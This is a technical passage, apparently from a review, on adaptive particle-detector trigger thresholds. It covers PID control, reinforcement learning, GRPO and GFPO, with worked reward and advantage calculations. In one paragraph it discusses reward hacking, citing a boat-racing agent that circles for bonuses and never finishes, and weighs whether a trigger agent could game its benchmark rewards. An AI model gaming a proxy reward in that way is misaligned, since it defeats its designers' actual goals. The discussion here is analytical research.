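The local controller performs close to the ideal one in all three versions. Its rates, efficiencies and shares of the two paths change in largely the same way, and it records nearly as much signal over the whole fill. A better controller could therefore gain little signal efficiency on this test bed. It could improve rate stability somewhat, but much of the ideal controller's advantage there is unattainable because it comes from adjusting to unpredictable random fluctuations in a batch.

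The team reports similar behaviour on real data, with stable rates and rising efficiency, although the AD trigger is more volatile than in simulation. The text and summary plots identify the test run as Run 283408, but the detailed plots for two paths are labelled Run 283876, which the team used to train the autoencoder. This may be a labelling error. If it is not, those plots show the AD trigger's behaviour on its own training data.

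The local search also needs more information than a PD controller, which uses only the number of accepted events. The search must work out what a hundred other pairs of thresholds would have accepted, including looser ones. This is easy in the replay, which also contains the rejected events. The search also needs much more computation as paths are added. With ten values per threshold, there are 100 combinations for two paths, 1,000 for three and ten billion for ten.

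### Feedback in other experiments, and its limits

PD control has only two gains per path and needs only a few arithmetic operations per update, and an operator can trace every threshold change back to two measured rates. Physicists have also used this kind of control in running detectors. *The Antarctic Impulsive Transient Antenna Ultra-high Energy Neutrino Detector Design* (2008) describes a balloon experiment that used a PID loop, tuned in the laboratory, to keep 256 trigger channels at equal rates as the Sun and the galactic centre moved through the antennas' view.

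*Design and Performance of an Interferometric Trigger Array for Radio Detection* (2018) reports a similar system in the ice near the South Pole. Its software updates the thresholds for 15 directions every second, using the proportional and integral terms but not the derivative. This controller is equivalent to the one for the LHC, despite the different choice of terms, if the software applies them to the threshold itself and not to its change. The software also limits how far a threshold can rise in one step, so a short burst of events does not set it too high.

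A separate feedback loop for each threshold works in these detectors because each channel has its own target rate. But the trigger paths in an LHC menu share a budget, so Emami and colleagues moved to a joint cost function.

Feedback also responds only after an error has occurred. If the rate suddenly jumps by 50 kHz and the controller corrects 40% of the error each time, the excess falls to 30, 18, 11 and then 6 kHz. Those four corrections take at least 40 minutes in the replay but would take four seconds in a live trigger with one update per second, so part of the delay comes from the test bed. An experiment could also avoid some of the delay by looking up a suitable threshold for the current luminosity in a table, much as CMS does with its prescale columns. The comparison does not include such a table, although it would be a stronger baseline than a fixed threshold.

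Some experiments accept a less steady rate to keep the threshold constant. FACT, a telescope that detects flashes of light from particle showers in the atmosphere, adjusts its threshold at the start of each run and then normally holds it for about five minutes. According to *Design and Operation of FACT* (2013), this keeps the telescope's minimum detectable energy stable within each run.

Later tests on real data weaken another of Ding's arguments for moving to reinforcement learning, that a PD controller performs poorly if the background distribution changes. The PD controller that Emami and colleagues had tuned on simulation still removed the drift in real data, although the AD threshold for the same rejection had doubled from about 133 to 267 because the team had trained a new network. If the scores simply stretched by a factor of two, the old gains would correct only half as large a share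 of each error, which a PD controller can tolerate when the drift is slow. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, Ding and colleagues later used a PID controller as the baseline for their agent.

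## Stating the task for a learning agent

The feedback controllers follow a formula that people wrote down, with only the gains left to tune. A reinforcement learning agent has to find its own rule by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The action helps to determine the next state, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy maps each state to probabilities for the possible actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, which is a sum of future rewards:

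$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1}\gamma^k R_{t+k}$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $T$ the number of steps, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The designer has to define the state, the actions and the reward, but doesn't need to know the right threshold in advance.

### What the agent observes and does

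*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* sets out the definitions that Ding and colleagues chose. The state has two parts:

$$s_t=(h_t,\,u_t),\qquad u_t=(c_t,\ \hat r_t,\ \Delta c_{t-1})$$

The summary $h_t$ is a fixed-length list of numbers that describes the trigger scores (H_T or anomaly score) and N_PV of the latest $K$ events. The rest of the agent's input is the current threshold $c_t$, the measured background rate $\hat r_t$, and the last change of threshold, $\Delta c_{t-1}=c_t-c_{t-1}$. In one place the paper also lists the previous rate. With both rates and the last change of threshold, the agent can estimate how strongly the rate responds to the threshold, although counting noise makes the estimate less precise.

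The summary may well be the most valuable part. A PD controller uses only the measured rate, which in a batch of 20,000 events depends on about 50 accepted ones, so it is uncertain by 14%. The average N_PV uses all 20,000 events, so if single events scatter by 5 vertices, it is accurate to $5/\sqrt{20{,}000}$, or 0.04 vertices. An agent with this information can follow the decline in pileup almost without noise and learn which threshold suits each pileup level, much like a table of thresholds for each luminosity. If the agent beats a PID controller, its advantage could therefore come from better information rather than a better method. Giving a simple controller the same summary would show which is responsible.

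The action $a_t$ is a step up or down from a fixed list, and the new threshold is

$$c_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}(c_t+a_t,\ c_{\min},\ c_{\max})$$

The clip function replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest limit and leaves other values unchanged. If the list of allowed changes is −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 GeV, an agent at 205 GeV can choose any whole number from 203 to 207 GeV. If one GeV changes the rate by 4 kHz, whole steps can bring the true rate to within 2 kHz of the target, which is precise enough given the 14 kHz of noise in each measurement.

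Because the agent acts only between batches, one of the survey's arguments for reinforcement learning in triggers, that small policies can decide fast enough, carries little weight here. Another is stronger. The number of accepted events jumps whenever the threshold passes an event's score, so the reward has no useful gradient with respect to the threshold, and reinforcement learning does not need one. (The local grid search of Emami and colleagues does not need one either.)

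### The reward

The reward combines a score for the background rate, a score for signal efficiency and a charge for moving the threshold:

$$R_t=\lambda_1\,\rho(r_{t+1})+(1-\lambda_1)\,S_{t+1}-\lambda_2\,\frac{|\Delta c_{t-1}|}{\Delta c_{\max}}$$

$$S_{t+1}=\alpha\,\epsilon_{t\bar t}+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon_{4b}$$

$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases}1-\left(\dfrac{|r-r_B^\star|}{\delta_B}\right)^2 & \text{if } |r-r_B^\star|\le\delta_B\\[2ex] -\left(\dfrac{|r-r_B^\star|}{\delta_B}-1\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

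Here $\rho$ is the rate score and $S$ is the signal score. The rate $r_{t+1}$, the efficiency for top-quark pairs $\epsilon_{t\bar t}$ and the efficiency for Higgs decays $\epsilon_{4b}$ come from the step after the action. $r_B^\star$ is the target rate and $\delta_B$ is the tolerance. The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\alpha$ set the priorities, and $\Delta c_{\max}$ is the largest permitted step.

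With an illustrative target of 100 kHz and a tolerance of 10 kHz, a rate of 100 kHz scores 1. At 105 kHz the error is half the tolerance, so the score is $1-0.5^2=0.75$. At 110 kHz, the edge of the band, the score is 0, and at 120 kHz it is $-(2-1)=-1$. Rates below the target score the same as rates equally far above it.

For a complete example, suppose the rate is 105 kHz, the trigger keeps 94% of the top-quark pairs and 18% of the Higgs decays, and the threshold has moved by half the permitted maximum. With made-up weights of $\lambda_1=0.5$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=0.1$, the reward is

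$$R=0.5\times0.75+0.5\times(0.47+0.09)-0.1\times0.5=0.605$$

The penalty on threshold changes discourages the agent from reacting to chance fluctuations, but its index is odd. Read literally, $\Delta c_{t-1}$ is the change that produced the current threshold, so the penalty for a step would arrive one step late. The survey keeps the paper's notation but explains the term as a penalty on each step's own change.

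The noise that this penalty guards against also affects the rate score. With a target of 100 kHz, a tolerance of 10 kHz and batches of 20,000 events, even a perfectly set threshold would average a rate score of about 0, because the measured rate would often fall outside the band. A threshold that put the true rate 10 kHz off target would average about −0.3. Scores from single batches scatter by about 0.9, so the agent would need dozens of batches to tell the two thresholds apart reliably. Simulation can supply that many batches, which is one reason to train the agent in simulation. A wider band or larger batches would also make the difference clearer.

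### Trading rate against signal

A looser cut raises both rate and efficiency, so the signal term mainly breaks ties between the two sides of the band. Rates of 95 and 105 kHz get the same rate score, but the trigger keeps more signal at 105 kHz.

How far above the target the agent should aim depends on $\lambda_1$. Assume that every additional 10 kHz raises the weighted signal efficiency by 1 percentage point, and ignore the noise. If $k$ is the gain in efficiency per kHz, here 0.001, the reward inside the band is highest at an offset of

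$$\Delta^\star=\frac{1-\lambda_1}{\lambda_1}\cdot\frac{k\,\delta_B^2}{2}$$

| Weight on the rate, $\lambda_1$ | Best offset above the target |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 kHz |
| 0.1 | 0.45 kHz |
| 0.02 | 2.5 kHz |
| 0.01 | 5 kHz |

With equal weights, the signal term has little effect on the reward, because efficiencies change by a few percentage points at most, while the rate score falls by 1 between the target and the edge of the band.

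Below a weight of about 0.01, the best policy would be to leave the band. The penalty is half as steep just outside the band as just inside it, so once the signal term outweighs the outer slope, the reward keeps growing with the rate for as long as the efficiency keeps rising at the assumed pace. A penalty that became steeper at the edge would avoid this. The survey warns that weighted sums in general are sensitive to the choice of weights and reports that existing trigger controllers tune theirs by grid search.

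The reward's shape inside the band does have an advantage over the cost functions of Emami and colleagues, which penalise a rate error in proportion to its size. Their penalty rises as much over the first kHz of error as over any later kHz, whereas here an error of 1 kHz lowers the reward by only 0.01. The agent can therefore use small amounts of slack in the rate, and has little reason to correct errors much smaller than the noise.

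The weight $\alpha$ divides the signal term between the two benchmark processes. With equal weights, a gain of one percentage point in either efficiency counts the same, but it means about 1% more top-quark pairs or more than 5% more Higgs decays, because the trigger keeps a much smaller fraction of the Higgs decays. To reward relative gains instead, an experiment would have to give the Higgs decays more weight or divide each efficiency by its maximum, as LHCb does.

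### Known signals in place of unknown ones

A trigger's purpose is to help physicists make measurements and discoveries. Nobody can calculate how well it does this while the detector is running, so the two benchmark efficiencies serve as a substitute. Training an agent on a substitute risks reward hacking, in which the agent scores well in a way its designers did not want. The survey's example is a boat-racing agent that circled to collect bonus items and never finished the race.

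The concern seems greatest for the AD trigger, which is meant to catch events that nobody has thought of, because its agent earns rewards for two processes that physicists chose in advance. However, the agent can only loosen or tighten the trigger. It cannot change how the autoencoder ranks events, so it cannot make the trigger favour top quarks over something unknown. At any threshold, the trigger keeps the events with the highest anomaly scores. The choice of benchmarks would matter much more if one agent divided a budget between several paths, because it could then allocate very little to a path that contributed little to the benchmarks.

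One alternative the survey suggests is a reward that favours events that are improbable under a model of ordinary collisions. Another is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers the goals of trigger experts from their past threshold and prescale changes. Records of those changes, like all ordinary physics data, contain little information about looser thresholds.

The formula has no term for computing load. In her 2025 talk, Ding described an agent that would balance bandwidth, computing and sensitivity to new physics. Emami and colleagues included computing in their cost functions and suggested that these functions could guide an agent's training. The omission is minor for a single path with a fixed target rate, since the agent can do little to change the mix of accepted events.

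The reward, which depends on the library of simulated signals, is needed only during training. None of the listed inputs requires the library, so a trained policy can set thresholds without it. The local controller of Emami and colleagues, by contrast, must evaluate its cost function for every batch.

### Limiting each step and separating the triggers

A "safety shield" limits every threshold change to between $-\Delta c_{\max}$ and $+\Delta c_{\max}$, whatever the policy proposes. The survey justifies this limit by the detector's limited read-out bandwidth. If the largest step is 2 GeV and each GeV changes the rate by 4 kHz, a single bad decision can raise the rate by only about 8 kHz.

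The shield limits how fast the threshold moves, but it does not guarantee that the rate stays in the band. A long series of small steps in the wrong direction can still overload the read-out. The limit also slows the response to a real emergency. After a sudden jump from 100 to 150 kHz, an agent with steps of 2 GeV needs five batches, or about 50 minutes in the replay, to bring the rate back to 110 kHz. Raising a threshold can only lower the rate, so a limit on downward steps alone would protect the read-out equally well and allow a faster recovery. However, the upward limit prevents one noisy batch from causing a large loss of signal.

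Ding and colleagues train a separate policy for each trigger, which keeps each agent's set of actions small. With five possible steps, one agent chooses among five actions, but a joint agent for ten paths would choose among $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million. Separate policies also suit the two thresholds, which have different units. However, neither policy accounts for the other trigger's rate, so together they cannot manage a shared budget.

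Moving the AD policy to real data adds another difficulty, because the new autoencoder can produce scores on a different scale. If the scores doubled, the policy would receive unfamiliar inputs and its steps would be half as large relative to the scores, unless the program rescaled both inputs and steps.

### Learning the value of each step

The simplest learning agent that Ding and colleagues tested is a deep Q-network (DQN). Its neural network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. The network takes the state as input and produces one value for each possible action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value.

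After each action, the program computes a better estimate from the reward and the state $s'$ that followed, and trains the network to reduce the squared difference:

$$y=R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{loss}=\left(y-Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

Suppose the network gives a value of 4.8 to lowering the threshold by 1 GeV. The agent does so and receives a reward of 0.6, and the best action in the next state has a value of 5.0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the improved estimate is $0.6+0.9\times5.0=5.1$, so training raises the value of the agent's action from 4.8 towards 5.1.

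Two additions make the training stable. Successive batches resemble each other, so the program stores past experience and trains on random samples of it. It also calculates $y$ with an older copy of the network, which it updates only occasionally, because otherwise each training step would shift its own target. To explore, the agent takes random actions, nearly always at the beginning and typically 5% of the time at the end. Random thresholds do no harm in a simulation, but they would cause a live trigger to lose data.

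DQN's main strength, estimating consequences far into the future, is of limited use here because the threshold does not affect which collisions come next. An action affects later rewards only because the next threshold starts from the current one, so a poor choice can take several steps of limited size to undo. The task is therefore close to a contextual bandit, in which no decision affects later ones and the agent needs to predict only the immediate reward.

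Noise is a greater problem, because the formula for $y$ uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, which tends to be too high. If five steps are equally good and the estimates have independent errors of about 0.2, the largest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.23 on average. Double DQN, a later variant, reduces this bias by using one network to choose the action and another to evaluate it.

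### Other ways to impose a limit

The tolerance band affects a DQN only through the reward, which is lower outside the band, so a large enough gain in signal can outweigh the penalty. According to the survey, such soft penalties are inadequate where a single violation could destroy equipment, such as an accelerator's superconducting magnets. An excessive trigger rate causes data loss but does not damage the detector, so a soft penalty is easier to defend here. Still, researchers have developed several stricter methods.

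Most of them start from a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its return while the expected total of some cost $C$ stays below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t C_t\Big]\le d$$

If the cost were the background rate, a trigger alternating between 80 and 120 kHz would meet an average limit of 100 kHz without a single batch inside a 10 kHz band. If the cost is instead 1 for each batch outside the band and 0 for each batch inside, the average cost is one minus the in-band fraction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on an expected value from limits on a probability and limits that apply in every state.

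A fixed penalty cannot guarantee any of these. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that training with a penalty may produce a solution that breaks the limit. The researcher then has to change the coefficient and train again. In one of the paper's comparisons, the penalty coefficient that came closest to the required limit gave 74% accuracy, while a method that adjusted the coefficient during training reached 84%.

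This adjustable coefficient is a Lagrange multiplier, $\mu$. The agent maximises its reward minus $\mu$ times the cost, and after each round of training the program updates the multiplier:

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \mu+\eta\,(\bar C-d)\right)$$

Here $\bar C$ is the measured cost and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose at most 10% of batches may fall outside the band, but 30% do, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The multiplier then rises by 0.1 per round until violations become rarer. If they drop to 5%, it falls by 0.025 per round.

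The multiplier adds up past violations, just as the integral term of a PID controller adds up past errors, and it can overshoot for the same reason. It keeps rising until the violations stop, and by then the policy may be far too cautious. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), Ray and colleagues combined multipliers with standard policy training in 2019, and Stooke and colleagues added the other PID terms in 2020 to reduce the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances, and treats both earlier update rules as special cases. A limit that applies in every state may need a separate multiplier for each state, supplied by a second neural network. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training such networks stably as an open challenge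 and proposes a way to do it.

For a trigger with batches of 20,000 events and a 10 kHz tolerance, counting noise puts the measured rate outside the tolerance band 44% of the time, even with a perfect threshold. No policy could meet a 10% limit on these misses, so the multiplier would keep rising and the signal term would lose all influence. The limit would have to allow for the noise.

Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes the training step instead. Each update searches for a better policy close to the current one, using an approximation to predict whether the new policy would stay within the limit. If the current policy exceeds the limit, the update only reduces the cost, without regard to reward. A new policy can exceed the limit if the approximation is inaccurate, and the limit still applies to an average over many steps.

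Masks and shields act on individual actions. A mask removes forbidden actions from the list, while a shield replaces a forbidden proposal with a permitted one, often the nearest. Alshiekh and colleagues published an influential version of shielding in 2018. *ProSh* (2025) contrasts shielding with multipliers, which offer no formal guarantee during training or for the finished policy. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) combines the methods, using an adjustable penalty in training and correcting unsafe actions when the policy runs. In particle physics, according to the survey, most applications still use reward penalties and cautious limits on the size of actions.

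Chen told Castel that classical constrained methods change the training goal or the update rule but leave the policy learning from the same actions as before. This is true of penalties, multipliers and constrained updates, but less true of masks and shields, which can also restrict the agent's actions during training. Masks and shields, however, require a way to tell in advance which actions are acceptable. A live trigger cannot count how many future events will pass a new threshold, but a program that trains on stored events can count how many pass each candidate threshold. GFPO uses this kind of check during training to choose which actions the policy learns from.

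## Filtering candidate actions before comparing them

GFPO is a small change to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Ding and colleagues also adapted to the trigger. GRPO samples a group of actions and scores each one against the group's average. GFPO first discards some of the actions, then scores the rest against their own average.

### Scoring an answer against its own group

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a language model to solve mathematics problems. The method it simplifies, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the program can tell whether an answer did better or worse than expected. GRPO does without the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of those answers serves as the expectation. For a group of $G$ answers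 with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58 each. If three of the four are correct, each correct answer gets only 0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one.

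Training then changes the policy to increase

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(w_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{KL}$$

Here $w_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a good answer from 10% to 12% increases $J$, but raising it further does not. This limits how much a single group can change the policy. The last term penalises the distance $D_{KL}$ between the policy and a fixed reference policy. In a language model, the formula applies to every token (a word or part of a word), and every token in an answer has that answer's advantage.

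*DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each. The trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level exercises, and 51.7% of those in the harder MATH set. Training improved the majority vote over several answers but not the chance that at least one of them was right, so it made the model more consistent rather than more capable. GRPO can only reinforce what the policy already produces, which is a problem for a trigger if none of the sampled thresholds is good.

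GRPO was later used to train the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models and became a method of choice among open-source developers, according to *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026). In the trigger version, the state replaces the question and a change of threshold replaces the answer. Comparing immediate rewards suits the task fairly well, because a threshold has little effect beyond the next few batches.

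### When every candidate misses the band

Chen told Castel that on about 30% of the team's steps, none of the sampled candidates kept the rate within the tolerance band. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so some candidate always scores above average unless all of them score the same. GRPO therefore reinforces the least bad candidate, even if it violates the constraint. Chen calls this a structural failure that pushes the policy further out of the band. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* gives the same explanation for why unfiltered GRPO fails when conditions shift.

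Language models often have the opposite problem. If a program marks each answer only as right or wrong, a group of wrong answers gets equal rewards, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a weakness of GRPO. Mroueh and colleagues leave such groups out of training, as the earlier method DAPO does. Their rule would not help the trigger, because its reward is graded. Rates of 112 and 142 kHz both miss a band that ends at 110 kHz, but they score differently, so GRPO still reinforces whichever scores higher.

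A group may contain no feasible candidate, one whose implied rate lies inside the band, even when a suitable threshold change exists. If the policy gives that change a probability of 5%, a group contains it 34% of the time with 8 samples, 56% with 16, and 71% with 24. Larger groups don't help if the limit on each step puts the band out of reach. The best available action is then a large step in the right direction.

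Counting noise can also leave a group with no feasible candidates. If steps are limited to 2 GeV, as in the earlier example, the candidates reach 8 kHz either side of the current rate. With a tolerance of 10 kHz, no candidate is feasible once the measured rate is more than 18 kHz off target. With batches of 20,000 events and a target of 100 kHz, this would happen about 20% of the time even if the threshold were exactly right. The 30% that Chen reports may therefore include many steps that don't reflect an error in the policy, although a wider tolerance or larger batches would make this rarer.

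### The original filter, for shorter answers

Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues at Microsoft Research developed GFPO (*Sample More to Think Less*, 2025) to stop language models from writing ever longer answers during training. During GRPO training, the answers of the model Phi-4-reasoning-plus grew from about 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps. Much of the extra text was of no use. For 72% of the AIME 25 competition problems that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, the longer answers were more likely to be wrong.

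The reward already included a penalty for length, which proved insufficient. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore left the reward alone and changed which answers the model learned from. The program samples a larger group, sorts it by length and keeps the $k$ shortest answers, a set called $S$. It then computes

$$A_i=m_i\,\frac{R_i-\mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards within $S$. The mask $m_i$ is 1 for an answer in $S$ and 0 for any other, so rejected answers have zero advantage. Everything else in GRPO can stay the same. The filter decides which answers are short enough to consider, and the reward then mainly decides which of those are best.

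A second version ranks answers by reward per token, so a long answer can stay if its reward is high enough. A third version keeps more answers for harder questions, measuring difficulty by the group's average reward. Out of 16 answers per question, it keeps 8 for the hardest half of the questions, 6 for the next quarter and 4 for the easiest quarter.

The team trained Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters, for 100 steps and tested it on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The table gives averages over all five. The last column shows how much each version reduced the length added by GRPO.

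| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Added length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.2% | 9,500 | – |
| GRPO, 8 answers | 72.1% | 13,000 | 0% |
| GFPO, shortest 6 of 8 | 72.7% | 12,900 | 5% |
| GFPO, shortest 8 of 16 | 73.4% | 12,000 | 30% |
| GFPO, shortest 4 of 16 | 72.0% | 11,500 | 44% |
| GFPO, shortest 4 of 24 | 72.3% | 11,000 | 58% |
| GFPO, difficulty-dependent, 16 | 72.9% | 11,400 | 46% |
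| GFPO, reward per token, 8 of 16 | 71.7% | 10,200 | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy between GFPO and GRPO was statistically significant. The percentages in the last column are larger than the percentage change in total length because they exclude the 9,500 tokens the model used before training. Keeping 4 of 24 answers shortened the average answer by about 15%.

Filtering a group of the usual size achieved very little, because a group of 8 contains few short answers for the filter to select. Shrivastava and colleagues found that keeping between a quarter and a third of the group worked best, and that stricter filtering added little further benefit. The additional samples require more computing time during training, but the finished model saves computing time with every answer because its answers are shorter. A trigger policy produces a single small action at each step with or without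 filtering in training, so it has no comparable saving. The extra samples instead improve the chance that the group includes a feasible candidate.

### The filter for background rates

Length is something the program can measure for any answer. In the trigger version, the implied background rate takes its place. One training step works roughly as follows, with rejected candidates treated as in the original method:

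1. The policy receives the current state.
2. The program samples a group of candidate threshold changes from the policy, more than it will keep.
3. It applies the limits on step size and threshold to each candidate, then works out the background rate and signal efficiency that would result.
4. It keeps $k$ candidates according to one of two rules, GFPO-F or GFPO-FR.
5. It calculates the reward of each one it kept and normalises these rewards using only the kept set.
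6. It gives the rejected candidates zero advantage, updates the policy and continues with the stream.

GFPO-F keeps the candidates with the smallest absolute rate error, whether or not they are feasible. GFPO-FR puts feasible candidates first and ranks them by signal efficiency. If fewer than $k$ are feasible, it fills the remaining places with the out-of-band candidates closest to the band.

Apart from ties, the two rules produce different updates only if more than $k$ candidates are feasible. The band extends equally far on both sides of the target, so any feasible candidate has a smaller rate error than any infeasible one. If at most $k$ candidates are feasible, both GFPO-F and the other rule therefore keep all of them and fill the remaining places with the infeasible candidates nearest the target.

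In that case, GFPO-F keeps the candidates near the centre of the band. GFPO-FR favours the upper half because it ranks feasible candidates by signal efficiency, which rises with background rate on a given set of events. A policy trained with GFPO-FR should keep slightly more signal but leave the band more often, because its background rate has less room to fluctuate upward.

Noise affects which candidates the filter keeps. If chance makes all measured rates in a batch 14 kHz too high, a candidate with a true rate of 100 kHz appears at 114 kHz, and a filter with a tolerance of 10 kHz classes it as infeasible. A candidate with a true rate of 88 kHz appears at 102 kHz and counts as nearly ideal. These errors partly cancel over many batches, but a candidate classed as feasible in a single training step is only known to be feasible for that sample of events.

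### Six candidates, with and without a filter

To illustrate what the filters change, this example uses a target rate of 100 kHz, a tolerance of 10 kHz and no penalty for threshold movement. The reward is therefore $R=\lambda_1\rho+(1-\lambda_1)S$, where $\rho$ is the rate score, $S$ is the signal efficiency and $\lambda_1$ is the weight on the rate score. Each filter keeps three of six candidates.

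In group A, the candidates at 94, 99 and 107 kHz are feasible. Both filters keep exactly these three, so one GFPO column covers both filters.

| Rate (kHz) | Signal efficiency | Reward, $\lambda_1=0.3$ | GRPO advantage | GFPO advantage | Reward, $\lambda_1=0.02$ | GRPO advantage | GFPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0.60 | 0.360 | −0.48 | 0 | 0.584 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 94 | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.70 | −0.67 | 0.620 | −0.74 | −1.28 |
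| 99 | 0.64 | 0.745 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 0.647 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 107 | 0.67 | 0.622 | 0.68 | −0.74 | 0.667 | 0.62 | 1.16 |
| 113 | 0.69 | 0.393 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.670 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 125 | 0.73 | 0.061 | −1.79 | 0 | 0.685 | 1.16 | 0 |

For example, the candidate at 107 kHz has a rate score of 0.51. With a rate weight of 0.3, its reward is $0.3\times0.51+0.7\times0.67=0.622$. The six rewards have a mean of 0.468 and a standard deviation of 0.227, so its GRPO advantage is 0.68. The three feasible rewards have a mean of 0.664 and a standard deviation of 0.057, so its GFPO advantage is −0.74.

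With the low rate weight, GRPO favours the candidate at 125 kHz, far outside the band, because its high signal efficiency outweighs the small penalty. GFPO discards that candidate, as intended, and favours the one at 107 kHz, which has the most signal of the feasible candidates. The filter protects the policy from a badly chosen weight as long as the group contains enough feasible candidates.

With the higher weight, GRPO gives positive advantages to all three feasible candidates and negative ones to the rest, even without filtering. GFPO, by contrast, gives negative advantages to 94 and 107 kHz, although both are inside the band, and zero to 125 kHz. The advantages in the kept set add up to zero, so if the policy initially chooses all six candidates with equal probability, the first small update raises the probability of 99 kHz by lowering the probabilities of 94 and 107 kHz. The total probability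 of leaving the band does not change at first, but it should fall in later updates, once 99 kHz has become the most likely choice.

Shrivastava and colleagues saw a similar effect with answer length. Ranking answers by reward per token removed more of the added length than keeping only the shortest answers. This may be because the ranking retains some long wrong answers and penalises them, while keeping only the shortest gives the model no direct signal against the longest. In *DeepSeekMath*, too, GRPO outperformed a method that reinforced all correct answers equally and ignored wrong ones. A filter discards many bad examples, which can be useful in training.

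In group B, every candidate is above the band. GFPO-F keeps the three with the smallest errors. GFPO-FR has no feasible candidates to keep, so it fills its places with the same three.

| Rate (kHz) | Signal efficiency | Reward, $\lambda_1=0.3$ | GRPO advantage | GFPO advantage | Reward, $\lambda_1=0.02$ | GRPO advantage | GFPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 0.66 | 0.402 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.643 | −1.69 | −1.26 |
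| 116 | 0.68 | 0.296 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.654 | −0.81 | 0.08 |
| 121 | 0.70 | 0.160 | 0.43 | −1.27 | 0.664 | −0.09 | 1.18 |
| 127 | 0.72 | −0.006 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.672 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 134 | 0.74 | −0.202 | −0.84 | 0 | 0.677 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 142 | 0.76 | −0.428 | −1.63 | 0 | 0.681 | 1.19 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.3, GRPO does reinforce an infeasible action, as Chen describes. But it reinforces the action closest to the band most and discourages the furthest one most, so the update moves the policy back towards the band. If no permitted step can reach the band from the current threshold, this is what the agent should learn.

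With a weight of 0.02, the order is reversed, and GRPO moves the policy away from the band. The reward itself causes the reversal, because the comparison within the group only subtracts an average and divides by a positive number, which cannot change the order of the rewards. In group B, GRPO ranks the candidates strictly by closeness to the band if the weight is above about 0.048, and strictly in the opposite order if it is below about 0.024.

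These limits depend on how quickly signal efficiency rises with the background rate. In the example, efficiency rises steeply, by 10 percentage points between 112 and 142 kHz. If it rose by 1 percentage point per 10 kHz instead, GRPO would favour moving away from the band only at weights below about 0.01, where leaving the band is already the best policy under the reward.

The penalty for movement can make the problem appear at higher rate weights, because returning to the band takes a larger step than staying at the current threshold. Suppose that in group B the current threshold gives 127 kHz and reaching 112 kHz takes the largest permitted step, which carries a penalty of 0.1. Returning then gives a higher reward than staying only if the rate weight exceeds 0.10, compared with 0.04 without the penalty. This assumes the penalty applies to the candidate's own step. A penalty for the previous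 step, as in the published formula, would be the same for all candidates in the group and would cancel when GRPO subtracts the average.

GRPO does lose any record of how bad a group is as a whole. With the weight of 0.02, the rewards in group B differ by less than 0.04, but dividing by their standard deviation of 0.013 makes the advantages as large as those in group A. Mroueh and colleagues derive a guarantee for GRPO that is weaker in such cases. For rewards between 0 and 1, it gives a minimum improvement per update, reduced by a penalty for changing the policy. Part of that penalty grows with $(1-\sigma)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This ratio is 3.4 for group A with the higher weight and 75 for group B with the lower one, so small differences between poor candidates are a much less reliable guide to a better policy.

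A third illustrative group is needed to tell the two filters apart. Its rates are 92, 96, 100, 104, 108 and 115 kHz, with signal efficiencies of 0.61, 0.63, 0.64, 0.66, 0.67 and 0.70. Five candidates are feasible. GFPO-F keeps 96, 100 and 104 kHz, while GFPO-FR keeps 100, 104 and 108 kHz.

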